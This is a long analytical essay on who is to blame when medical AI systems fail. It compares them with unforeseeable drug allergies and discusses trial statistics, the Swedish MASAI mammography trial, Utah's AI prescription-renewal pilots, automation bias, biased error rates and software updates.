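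Now suppose that the drug causes a severe reaction in one person in 10,000. The chance that none of 3,000 patients will have it is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. The company may do everything properly, see no reactions and put the drug on sale. If 500,000 people then take it, about 50 of them will have the reaction. The company would have needed about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case beforehand, and about 765,000 for a reaction as rare as anaphylaxis from penicillin tablets.

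In its guidance *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts that some risks will become apparent only when tens of thousands or even millions of people use a drug. For long-term drugs for non-life-threatening conditions, it generally recommends testing the drug on 1,500 people, of whom 300 to 600 take it for six months and 100 for a year. By the rule of three, seeing no reactions among 1,500 people rules out only risks above 1 in 500. For a harm that takes a year to develop, seeing no cases among the 100 people rules out only risks above about 3%.

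The FDA adjusts these numbers to the drug. It accepts smaller trials for life-threatening diseases that have no good treatment, and suggests that larger ones may be appropriate if the drug is for healthy people or if a safe and effective alternative already exists. The regulator accepts less risk, and less uncertainty about that risk, when a drug offers less benefit. Simpson and Müller describe this sort of weighing for harm, and the FDA applies it to evidence as well.

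The arithmetic also works only if somebody notices the reactions. Hammad and colleagues explain that if doctors in a trial apply different definitions of liver damage, their mistakes will usually make a harmful drug look safer than it is. When the possible reaction is also a common illness, researchers need a control group. If some heart patients die suddenly while taking a new drug, no one can tell whether it killed them without knowing how many similar patients die without it. An AI system's rate of missed tumours likewise needs to be compared with that of radiologists, who also miss some.

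A program is in some ways easier to test than a drug, because a developer can run it on 100,000 old scans without endangering anyone. But only scans with tumours help measure the miss rate, and most scans contain none. Unusual cases are also as hard to find in a collection of scans as rare reactions are in a drug trial. If one lung tumour patient in 10,000 has the kind of surgical clip that causes the program to make errors, a test on 3,000 tumours has the same 74% chance of including no such patient. The test would then give a good estimate of the miss rate without revealing the problem with the clip.

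### The MASAI trial

Strong evidence now supports some AI systems. One of the best examples is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in European screening. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

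The researchers' main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last screening. They decided beforehand to call the new method "non-inferior" if they could rule out that it was more than 20% worse.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 of 53,043 women | 93 of 52,872 women |
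| Rate per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 of 420 (80.5%) | 262 of 355 (73.8%) |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the method also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that the AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. This is the best estimate, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Since 18% is less than 20%, the method passed the test that the researchers had set. If a million women had this kind of screening, one would expect about 1,760 interval cancers without the AI. With it, the best guess would be about 1,550, but the trial cannot rule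 out a figure as high as 2,080.

So the trial showed that women are probably at less risk of an interval cancer with the AI, and are very unlikely to be at much more risk. Strictly speaking, it did not show that they are at less risk, which Simpson and Müller's first condition would require.

The evidence that the AI helps to find cancers at screening is better. The difference between 80.5% and 73.8% is statistically significant, and it was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density, so the method does not seem to help some of these women at the expense of others. But the difference is not quite as impressive as it looks, because screening with the AI found 76 more cancers while there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance, most of the extra cancers must be ones that would have come to light more than two years later, or never. Finding a cancer early is valuable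 if it would have become dangerous, but some of these might not have.

A woman in the AI group who learned a year after screening that she had cancer is in much the same position as Andy. ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted only 20 to 30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. Her cancer does not show that the system was unreliable, or even that it missed anything.

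The trial gives a screening programme like Sweden's good reason to use this AI system in this way, and the programme would not be reckless to do so. The trial does not justify a hospital letting the AI read mammograms by itself. Gommers points out that at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial measured how well the radiologists and the software performed together. The researchers also used one type of mammography machine and one AI system, in a single country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists, and they did not record the women's race or ethnicity. If the method worked worse for some ethnic group, as in policy F, the trial could not have revealed it.

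### Reliable at what, and for whom

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that no one should ask whether a system is reliable without saying what it is for and who will use it. A rifle, for example, will jam more often in a forest than in a laboratory, and more often still in a sandy desert. How often it jams also depends on the soldier, since a trained marine in the desert will keep clearing out the sand.

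Another of its examples is a missile that homes in on the strongest source of radio waves. If soldiers fired it where there were both military radars and civilian transmitters, it might destroy a civilian transmitter. The missile would have worked as it always does, and the soldiers would have been negligent to use it there. Blaming the missile would be a mistake, and people who blame a medical program for failing on patients it was never meant for are often making a similar one.

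The article also says that a system must be predictable to be reliable. This can only be true if "predictable" refers to the system's failure rate. Otherwise, neither mefloquine nor the Swedish screening would count as reliable. The article itself accepts that a combat dog can be reliable even though nobody can see into its mind.

In breast screening, a small change in the task can matter a great deal. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study of 30,724 examinations from Norway's national programme. The Norwegian researchers propose that radiologists read only the scans that an AI system considers high-risk. They calculate that this could reduce radiologists' reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected.

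This may be a sensible trade, but the MASAI results don't support it. In Sweden a radiologist could catch the AI's mistakes on every mammogram, whereas under the Norwegian proposal no radiologist would look at most of the scans. The Norwegian scans were also of a different kind, which builds up a picture of the breast in layers. And the Norwegian study was retrospective, meaning that researchers applied the AI to old scans and worked out what would have happened. It didn't affect any woman's care, so it could not show how radiologists would behave if they knew that the AI had already removed the easy cases.

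England is running its own trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening rather than relying on the Swedish results alone. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports a £10 million programme that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives its name as EDITH and reports in December 2026 that recruitment has begun. The work is worth repeating because England screens women every three years, less often than Sweden, so a cancer that the AI misses has longer to grow before the next screening. A miss rate that is acceptable in Sweden might therefore be too high in England.

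### Who may set the standard

A company should not set the tolerance level for its own product, because it saves money by testing less and patients bear most of the risk. Individual doctors are not well placed to set it either, because one doctor will rarely see enough cases to notice a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

Simpson and Müller conclude that public authorities have a moral duty to set standards, and to test and license new technologies, when people cannot judge the risks for themselves or have not agreed to them. They note that officials license large bridges one at a time but license drugs by type, so that one approval covers every tablet. An AI system looks more like a drug, since every copy of the program is the same. But its failure rate may vary from one hospital to another, much as the same design of bridge may be safe on rock and unsafe on mud. A national licence can therefore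 establish that a program is good enough for some uses, but somebody still has to judge whether it is good enough for use in a particular hospital.

Statistics cannot settle what the standard should be. The MASAI researchers chose a margin of 20%, so they were prepared to call the new method non-inferior even if it led to slightly more interval cancers. This could be reasonable if it saved radiologists a lot of time, especially where there are too few of them. But the harm would fall on the women being screened, so radiologists should not make the choice alone. Patients should have some say, as they do when a doctor explains the risks of a drug and asks whether they want to take it.

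The legal standard may also differ from the moral one. Simpson and Müller think the law might have reason to demand perfect reliability even where morality does not, because this would push manufacturers to improve their products. It is more worrying when the law demands less than morality does. If a regulator permits a program to miss 10% of tumours when its makers could easily have reduced this to 4%, the program is legal but not sufficiently reliable in the sense that matters for blame. A designer who had no reason to doubt the regulator's standard might be innocent, like the engineer who followed a lax building code. But designers usually know better than any regulator what their program could have achieved, so they can seldom use this defence.

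## What makers and prescribers must do when they cannot predict the outcome

People who cannot predict a harm can still test for it, warn others, watch for it and prepare to treat it. Sparrow and Hatherley claim in a footnote to *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* that the people who design and use AI systems have the same duties in such cases as those who make and prescribe drugs.

Everyone must take reasonable care, but what counts as reasonable depends on what a person can do. The designer of an unpredictable program has options that the maker of an unpredictable drug lacks.

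### Testing before release

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until it has shown the FDA, through trials in people, that the drug is safe and works. The rules for AI are looser. The FDA treats software that performs a medical function as a device, and most AI devices reach the market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Showing this seldom requires a randomised trial like the Swedish one on breast screening. In the European Union, a public regulator approves new drugs, while private certification bodies check most diagnostic software.

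*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI that prescribes drugs, describes two recent pieces of FDA guidance. A draft from January 2025 covers AI devices but assumes that a human will interpret the output and make the decision. Guidance from January 2026 more clearly distinguishes decision-support software that counts as a device from software that doesn't. Autonomous agents are regulated as devices, but non-device software can reach doctors without FDA review.

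So the legal duties differ, but this doesn't undermine Sparrow and Hatherley's argument, which is about what people ought to do whether or not a regulator requires it. If anything, the designer has a heavier moral duty to test. Testing a program on old scans endangers nobody, so a designer has much less excuse for stopping at 300 scans than a drug company has for stopping at 1,500 patients.

### What a warning can contain

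A drug's label lists who it is for, its known risks and sometimes a test to do first. The documentation for an AI system can similarly state which patients and equipment the system suits and how often it fails in different groups. LaRocco and colleagues think a system that acts by itself should also estimate how likely it is to be right in each case, and stop and pass the case to a clinician when that estimate is too low.

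This helps only if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that the program is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. According to LaRocco and colleagues, neural networks are usually poorly calibrated, and language models tend to be overconfident. They also cite a 2021 finding that four well-known medical models had no way to decline to answer.

A program's uncertainty about a scan can have two sources. A faint shadow may be a small tumour or an old scar, and excellent radiologists may disagree about which. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, and more training data would not remove it. Uncertainty is epistemic when the program has had too few similar examples, as with a scan that shows a rare surgical clip, and more examples would help.

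A program can sometimes signal that a case is unfamiliar, which a penicillin tablet cannot do, so its designer has a duty that no drug company has. No one could have foreseen that the clip would cause a program to miss the tumour, but a program that referred every very unfamiliar scan to a radiologist would have referred this one. Methods for recognising unfamiliar cases are imperfect. Still, the missed tumour was not simply bad luck if a well-known method would probably have caught this case and the designer didn't bother to use it.

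### After release

The legal duties of drug and device makers, as written, are quite similar. US regulations give a drug company 15 calendar days to tell the FDA about a serious reaction that the label does not mention. A device maker has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its product may have caused or contributed to. EU law requires both to monitor their products and report serious harm.

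Waiting for reports works better for drugs than for diagnostic AI. If a patient comes out in hives ten minutes after taking a tablet, the tablet is an obvious suspect. When a program misses a tumour, nothing happens at first. The patient may be diagnosed with cancer a year later, and his doctors may never think of the old scan. A maker that relies on complaints will hear about only a fraction of the misses. To do its duty, it has to ask hospitals what later happened to the patients whose scans the program cleared.

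A drug company that learns of a problem can't repair the tablets, so it changes the label or withdraws the drug. A software company can often correct every copy of a program, which makes delay harder to excuse. But a correction may introduce new mistakes, so the company has to test it too, just as a drug company that changed its molecule would need new trials. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a warning from the health law scholar Michelle Mello about "scope creep", in which vendors make large changes to a system already in use with less scrutiny than it had at the start.

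### What the prescriber should do

Just as a doctor asks about past reactions before prescribing penicillin, she should find out whom an AI program's makers tested it on, and whether her patient is like them, before relying on it. She can't do all of this herself. The hospital has to check the scanners, but she may be the only one who knows that the patient has had lung surgery.

She should also weigh the alternatives, which for penicillin are other antibiotics. The alternative to the program is usually a radiologist, who also misses tumours and may take a week longer.

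A doctor mentions the risk of an allergic reaction partly so that the patient will recognise one and get help. Similarly, a patient who knows that a program read his scan, and that it misses some tumours, has more reason to come back if his cough gets worse. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a 2024 state law requires disclosure when someone interacts with AI in a regulated occupation. This requirement would not obviously cover a program that reads scans without interacting with the patient.

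A doctor who injects penicillin should have adrenaline to hand, and she will know when to use it because she knows what anaphylaxis looks like. But when an AI system reads a scan for her, a wrong report looks just like a right one, so the hardest part of her duty is noticing the error.

### Automation bias

LaRocco and colleagues cite several studies of automation bias, the tendency to trust a usually accurate machine too much. One of these studies looked at radiologists reading mammograms.

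It is reasonable for a physician to rely on the program after checking 500 of its reports and finding nothing wrong. She has good evidence that the next one will be right, and checking takes time she could spend on other patients. But the rarer the mistakes are, the less practice she gets at catching them, so a more reliable program may make her worse at checking it. Sparrow and Hatherley add that doctors may lose the skill if machines do the work for long enough. Drug allergies don't pose this problem, because prescribing penicillin doesn't make a doctor worse at recognising hives.

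People can also trust a system too little. Sparrow and Hatherley mention a patient who received 37 times the right dose of an antibiotic despite several computer warnings. Staff had stopped paying attention to the warnings, as people do when most of them are irrelevant. So a designer who makes a program flag everything to avoid blame has not taken good care of patients.

A hospital could have radiologists read a sample of scans without seeing the program's answer, which would keep them in practice and show what the program was missing. This would be a better precaution than telling doctors to stay alert, which does little. If the hospital instead gives one physician 300 reports a day to approve, it is mainly to blame for what she overlooks. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias in its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, though these do not yet apply to medical devices.

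### Whether doctors must defer

Sparrow and Hatherley claim that doctors will have to defer to machines that get better outcomes and, similarly, that hospitals will harm patients by using anything but the best system. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the warning about automation bias, which implies that deferring is a mistake rather than a duty.

The man who was coughing blood needed more tests however good the program was at reading scans, and a calculation shows why. Suppose the program misses 4% of tumours and correctly clears 90% of the people who have none. It clears a woman who has no symptoms and whose chance of having a tumour was 1% before the scan. Her chance is now

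(0.01 × 0.04) / (0.01 × 0.04 + 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 1 in 2,200.

The program also finds no tumour in the man, whose symptoms had put his chance of having one at 30%. The same calculation now puts it at roughly 1 in 50. The physician can trust the program equally in both cases and still order more tests for him but not for her.

If the program also takes the symptoms into account, the physician's decision to defer should depend on who tends to be right when they disagree. Suppose they disagree about 100 patients, and the program is right about 70 of them. If she always defers, 70 patients get the right answer, compared with 30 if she never defers. But suppose 20 of the 100 have had lung surgery, and she is right about 15 of those. If she overrides the program for these 20 and defers for the other 80, 80 patients get the right answer.

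A prescriber ought to defer to the program unless she can identify a kind of case in which she does better. A feeling that this patient is different is not enough, because she presumably disagreed just as sincerely in the cases where the program turned out to be right.

Doctors already treat drugs this way. They should normally prescribe whichever drug does best in trials, and a hunch is a poor reason not to. But they must not give that drug to someone with a known allergy to it. With that exception, Sparrow and Hatherley's duty to defer is reasonable.

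### AI that prescribes

So far a doctor has stood between the AI system and the patient, but in January 2026 Utah announced a pilot that could remove the doctor. In the pilot, an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026), the state agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract.

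State and federal laws otherwise limit prescribing to licensed professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). A proposed bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would let AI qualify as a prescriber. LaRocco and colleagues report that the FDA has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah (Associated Press, 2026, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*). A company could not put a new drug on sale without the FDA's approval.

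Utah's defence is that it is introducing the system in stages, much as researchers test a drug. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce (2026), a clinician reviews each prescription soon after the system issues it. A group of drugs can move to the second phase after 250 renewals in that group, if the results are good enough and the state agrees. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without serious harm exclude only risks above 1.2%. But these patients have already taken the drugs, so an allergic reaction is less likely than with a first prescription.

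TechTarget's percentages for the first five months mean that, out of every 1,000 requests, the system recommended renewal in 720 and passed 280 to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information, such as lab results, before approving the rest. They thought about 87 of the 280 referrals were overcautious. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the disagreements mostly involved mild risks.

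This is encouraging, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also judged the renewals from information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask a patient about a side effect, they would have seen nothing wrong.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. It wanted the state to suspend the pilot, because a safe renewal involves checking the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. A critic in Drug Topics (2026) adds that the system, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

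These points are fair, but a busy doctor may also renew lisinopril without seeing the patient. In May the state's AI office considered whether to require the system to check the patient's health record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the system with ordinary renewals, in which doctors often lack information too. The slides list better health-record requirements among the changes to the pilot. The revised contract also excludes the sedative butalbital and the heart drug flecainide, much as a regulator might narrow the approved use of a medicine.

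Doctronic's initial term ran to October 2026, and the state would decide on any extension. By then Utah had approved more pilots. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these could eventually provide drugs and care plans without human review. One of them, run by Nolla Health, issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Under the plan described in *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and physicians review its work daily. After that, they check only a weekly sample. The state's own account is stricter, with two physicians approving each prescription at first. In pilots of this kind, a severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and physicians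 then go back to approving every prescription.

In all these pilots, a licensed physician's name is on each prescription, but the state lets her approve a protocol instead of each prescription individually. She may never see the prescription or meet the patient. She is then responsible for whether the protocol includes the right questions, when it hands a patient over to a human, and whether anyone checks the results. This could work well, because a tired doctor sometimes forgets to ask about allergies, whereas every patient gets the question once it is in the program. But leaving the question out also affects every patient, and the people who wrote and approved the protocol are to blame for that.

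### What prescribers think

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American clinicians authorized to prescribe. Three quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Few supported letting AI prescribe without a clinician's approval. For patients without complex conditions, 23.5% supported it for refills of low-risk drugs. No more than 5% supported it for new prescriptions or for refills of high-risk drugs.

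The researchers then described a system that stops and passes a case to a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a set level. About 67% of the clinicians would not permit AI to prescribe without this feature. The clinicians also compared two such systems with one that never hands over a case, on a scale from 1 (much less safe) to 5 (much safer). The system with calibrated confidence scored 3.71, and the one with badly calibrated confidence scored 2.06. So the clinicians thought a badly calibrated safeguard was worse than none, perhaps because people would rely on it.

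The clinicians' preferences also depended on why the system was unsure. If the evidence supported several treatments, 71% wanted to see the options and only 15% wanted no recommendation. If the system had seen too few similar patients, 47% wanted no recommendation and 37% still wanted the options. LaRocco and colleagues would withhold the recommendation in such cases to prevent automation bias, but fewer than half of the clinicians agreed.

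Finally, the clinicians read four stories in which an AI system issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. In two, the system prescribed alone, without reporting its confidence. In the other two, it reported its confidence and referred the case to a clinician, who agreed with it. Respondents rated the responsibility of the developer, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5.

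On average, respondents gave the organisations more responsibility than the individuals in every story. This is a little misleading, because the average for individuals combines the clinician with the patient, whom respondents blamed least throughout, even though the patient had consented to the AI. When the clinician had reviewed the case, respondents gave her slightly more responsibility (0.16 points) if the system had been unsure than if it had been confident.

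Most respondents worked in one university hospital system, and clinicians have an interest in who gets blamed. One wrote that they would never want to use AI if clinicians had any responsibility for its mistakes. That goes too far, since a doctor who prescribes penicillin is responsible for prescribing it sensibly. But it would be unfair to blame a clinician for missing a mistake she had neither the time nor the information to catch. The survey did not ask how much responsibility clinicians would accept if they had to review cases in a hurry.

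LaRocco and colleagues admit that their safeguards would leave an AI prescriber with little autonomy, and they think that is as it should be.

### When a failure stops being blameless

Suppose a woman asks an AI system to renew her prescription for lisinopril, a drug that occasionally makes a patient's face and throat swell, sometimes after years without trouble. The system asks about side effects, she reports none, and it renews the prescription. A week later her throat swells and she nearly dies. A careful doctor would have renewed the drug too, so the case is much like anaphylaxis in a patient with no history of allergy, and there is no reason to blame anyone.

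Suppose that her lip had swollen for a day the month before, which is a known warning sign with lisinopril. If the system's questions didn't cover swelling, the people who designed and approved them did wrong. If she reported the swelling and the system renewed the drug anyway, whether they were at fault depends on how they had tested it. They were careless if they had tried only five answers like hers, but they may have done all that anyone could reasonably expect if they had tried thousands and the system had passed every one to a physician.

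The system may instead have referred the patient to a physician, who approved the renewal after four seconds. The physician did wrong, but most of the blame belongs to the company if it expected the physician to review 600 requests a day. And if the company had heard of two similar cases in the previous month and changed nothing, it is to blame for what happened to this patient, even if no one could have foreseen the first two cases.

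## Other differences between a failing AI system and a drug allergy

Apart from agency, a failing AI system differs from a drug allergy in at least six ways. Each difference might show that someone did wrong when the system failed, might only add to what people must do to avoid blame, or might have no bearing on blame.

### The patient's body and the company's program

An allergic reaction to penicillin usually results from the patient's unusual immune system rather than a fault in the tablet, which other patients take safely. When a program misses a tumour, the scan may be ordinary, and the mistake is in the program. One could therefore argue that the allergy is bad luck, while the missed tumour is a defect for which the maker should answer.

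The contrast is less sharp than this. The reactions to cetuximab in Tennessee depended on the sugar in the drug as well as on the patients' antibodies. Likewise, the program missed the tumour because of both its own weakness and the patient's rare surgical clip, and the weakness did no harm to people without a clip.

A more important difference is that a designer can alter a program, whereas a drug company cannot alter its customers' immune systems. The designer therefore has a duty to look for mistakes and correct them. A mistake does not mean that the designer neglected this duty, because no one knows how to build a program that reads every scan correctly.

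Companies could also abuse the idea that the problem lies in the patient, as it does with an allergy. If a skin cancer program does badly on dark skin, its maker might describe dark-skinned patients as unusual cases. But dark skin is not unusual, and the program does badly because of the images its developers chose.

### One fault and many patients

One patient's reaction to penicillin is very weak evidence about whether the next patient will have one, but every copy of a piece of software has the same faults. Sparrow and Hatherley's *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* warns that a widely used AI system is a single point of failure, and that its mistakes could reach hundreds of thousands of patients, far more than any one doctor could harm.

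Suppose a million people take a drug each year and one in 10,000 has a severe reaction. There will be about 100 reactions a year, almost always between 70 and 130. Now suppose a program serves a million patients a year and harms nobody in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year develops a fault that injures 10,000. It also injures an average of 100 people a year, so each patient's risk is the same 1 in 10,000. A patient who cared only about her own safety would have no reason to prefer one to the other, but a health service would have reason to prefer the drug, because it could treat 100 injured people a year much more easily than 10,000 at once.

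The program is also harder to test, because the rule of three works only if the cases are independent. If the fault is absent during the trial, testing the program on 300,000 patients would reveal no more about it than testing it on 3,000, because the company would still have observed only one year of the program's operation.

Bad luck does not become wrongdoing because it harms more people. If the surgical clip caused 60 missed tumours in the first month, and no one had any reason to suspect it, no one would be more at fault than if it had caused only one.

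The number of people at risk affects how much care is reasonable. Suppose a check costs £200,000 and has a 1% chance of revealing a fault that would injure one patient in 500. In a small hospital that uses the system on 1,000 patients, the check would prevent 0.02 injuries on average, at a cost of £10 million per injury. In a national programme that uses it on a million patients, the check would prevent 20, at £10,000 per injury. Skipping the check could be sensible for the hospital but negligent for the national programme, even though the fault is the same. The maker of a widely used system should also release changes to a few hospitals first, and hospitals should keep enough radiologists to manage if they have to switch the system off.

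Drugs occasionally fail in this way too, as when a factory contaminates a batch, but the damage usually stops with the batch. Driverless cars are a clearer case. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that the American road safety regulator is investigating whether a 2025 software recall worked. A human driver who ignores the stop sign on a school bus is a danger on one road at a time, while a fault in a company's software may be in every car it runs. If the recall did not work, the company could hardly call the next such incident unforeseeable.

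### People who never agreed to the risk

A patient who takes penicillin has normally agreed to a small risk. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car has agreed to nothing.

However, a doctor is blameless for an unforeseeable allergic reaction mainly because she took care and the drug was the patient's best chance, and less because the patient consented. An unconscious patient with meningitis can't agree to an antibiotic, but if he turns out to be allergic, his doctor is no more to blame than if he had signed a form. Even a patient who does consent can't knowingly accept a particular risk that no one has discovered.

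Patients often don't consent to medical AI either. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) point out in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* that doctors do not usually have to tell patients which technologies informed their advice. They think consent matters more when AI helps deliver the treatment, as in robotic surgery. If such a system keeps learning, a patient who returns a year later may face different risks from those she accepted the first time.

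The man with the missed tumour may therefore never have heard of the program that analysed his scan. But the hospital used it partly to help him, whereas a driverless car is not on the road to help the pedestrian it hits.

Vaccination is a closer medical parallel to the self-driving car than penicillin is, because it affects other people's risks as well as the patient's. Bhargava and Berkey (2016) argue in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* that the main reasons for compulsory vaccination could also support requiring people to use autonomous vehicles. They think that, under certain conditions, driving an ordinary car would become as wrong as driving drunk. A compulsory vaccine may cause a severe reaction in someone who never wanted it, but if the vaccine was well tested and the need for it was great enough, the officials who required it did not necessarily do wrong. So a person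 can be harmed by something they did not consent to even when nobody has done wrong.

The lack of consent raises the standard that the maker has to meet. Monash University's *Safety assurance system for automated vehicles*, a submission to an Australian transport authority, says it is unethical to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers. It also supports banning manual driving once driverless cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do, since human drivers would then be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots".

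Harm to third parties should be counted separately. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and that driverless cars would kill 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, but the cars would make passengers safer while putting pedestrians in more danger. A company that knew this and sold the cars anyway would wrong the pedestrians, even though no one could predict any particular crash. If the cars would kill only 30 pedestrians, a death might be nobody's fault, because pedestrians would then be like the villagers below Simpson and Müller's dam, who face a new danger but are safer overall.

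### Unequal error rates

AI errors often fall more heavily on groups that are missing from the training data. Drug reactions are also unevenly spread. For example, the gene variant that makes abacavir dangerous is much rarer in Black people. Hatherley and Sparrow note that side effects occur at different rates in people of different races and sexes.

The causes differ, though, because somebody chose the scans used to train the program, whereas nobody chose who would inherit the gene variant. Errors concentrated in one group are a reason to examine the developers' work. If they didn't measure the program's performance in that group, or measured it and didn't disclose the results, they probably did wrong. If they warned buyers not to use the program on these patients, they have a better defence, though not a complete one if suitable scans were easy to get.

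Drug companies are open to a similar charge, because they choose whom to recruit for trials.

Including everyone in the training data does not always solve the problem. Suppose a blood test result above 10 indicates a disease in nine tenths of the population, but a result above 6 does in the remaining tenth. Developers train a program to find the single cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes overall. Even if the data includes both groups in the right proportions, the cut-off will probably be close to 10, because the larger group has nine times as many people. The program will miss many sick people in the smaller group. A cut-off of 8 would catch some of them but cause more mistakes in the larger group.

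Researchers call this aggregation bias. The developers could use two cut-offs if they knew which group each patient belonged to. They could also let each hospital's copy of the program learn from its own patients. Hatherley and Sparrow think this could help minorities, but some copies might become much worse than others. They think choosing between one system for everybody and many local ones is partly a choice about whose health to put first.

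Unequal error rates therefore don't prove wrongdoing. A developer may have done nothing wrong if they measured the rates, published them and chose a reasonable compromise, but one who never measured them can't claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Software that changes after approval

Software changes, whereas penicillin is the same molecule it was when doctors first prescribed it. Hatherley and Sparrow observe that regulators designed their methods for products that do not evolve, such as drugs. An AI system that keeps learning may give different answers this year from last year, and copies in different hospitals may begin to differ from each other. Its performance may also fall suddenly because of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning overwrites old learning.

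When Hatherley and Sparrow wrote, regulators had approved only frozen, or "locked", medical systems. But companies update locked systems too. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) allows a company to describe its planned changes, how it will test them and what effects it expects. If the agency authorises the device with this plan, the company does not have to apply again for each planned change.

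Leaving software alone can also be dangerous. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes how a system gets worse when the world no longer matches its training data. A hospital may change its record-keeping software, richer people may move into the area, or a celebrity's diagnosis may send many worried people to their doctors. Penicillin has similarly become less useful because many bacteria are now resistant to it. So a maker who never updates a program may be more at fault than one who does.

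An update can do harm even if it makes the program more accurate. Doctors learn from experience when to trust a program. Hatherley cites research in which updates disrupted this knowledge, and the joint performance of people and machines dropped sharply before recovering.

For example, suppose a program misses 40 of every 1,000 tumours, and 30 of these are at the top of the lung. The physician has learned to check there and catches 25 of them, so 15 tumours go undetected. An update reduces the program's misses to 30, but now 25 of them are behind the heart and only five are at the top of the lung. She still checks the top of the lung and catches four, so 26 tumours go undetected, although the program has improved.

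A doctor can make better use of an updated AI system if she is told what has changed. *Update Opacity* (2026) discusses a program for stroke patients that its maker retrains after the hospitals' scanners get a firmware upgrade. It suggests a short on-screen notice warning doctors that recommendations about transferring patients over 75 may differ from before, with the details one click away. A maker who leaves doctors to discover such a change is like a drug company that changes a tablet's strength without changing the label.

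An approved AI program can fail without anyone having done wrong, but approval is a weaker defence for its maker than for a drug's maker. The AI maker needs evidence of how the version that failed performs in conditions like those in which it failed.

### Systems that no one can explain

Sparrow and Hatherley took the examples of aspirin and lithium from Alex John London, who used them in 2019 to argue that doctors should not insist on being able to explain how medical AI works. London thinks this demand is unreasonable because medicine knows too little about the causes of most diseases. It is usually better to test whether something works than to trust a theory of why it should. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because their theory of the disease implied that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials showed that the theory was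 wrong.

On this view, a general preference for simple models over more accurate ones is "a lethal prejudice", unless there is good reason to think patients gain something in return. It follows that a physician is not at fault just because she can't explain why a program cleared a scan. But she would be at fault for relying on a program that no one had tested properly, as she would be for prescribing an untested drug.

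Sparrow and Hatherley accepted the comparison as far as medical outcomes went. In a longer, later reply to London, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), they and Howard call the comparison a powerful argument against refusing to use opaque systems at all, but say it leaves open whether a hospital should prefer a system that doctors can understand, if there is one. An accurate system helps patients only if doctors respond well to its advice, and people are more inclined to reject a program's advice when they cannot see how it works. For example, if an opaque program could correct 60 of a hospital's mistakes but doctors accepted only 30 of those corrections, patients would be better off with a more understandable program that could correct 50, of which doctors accepted 40.

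Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who thinks the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. She says simpler models often do as well as neural networks, particularly on well-organised data such as medical records.

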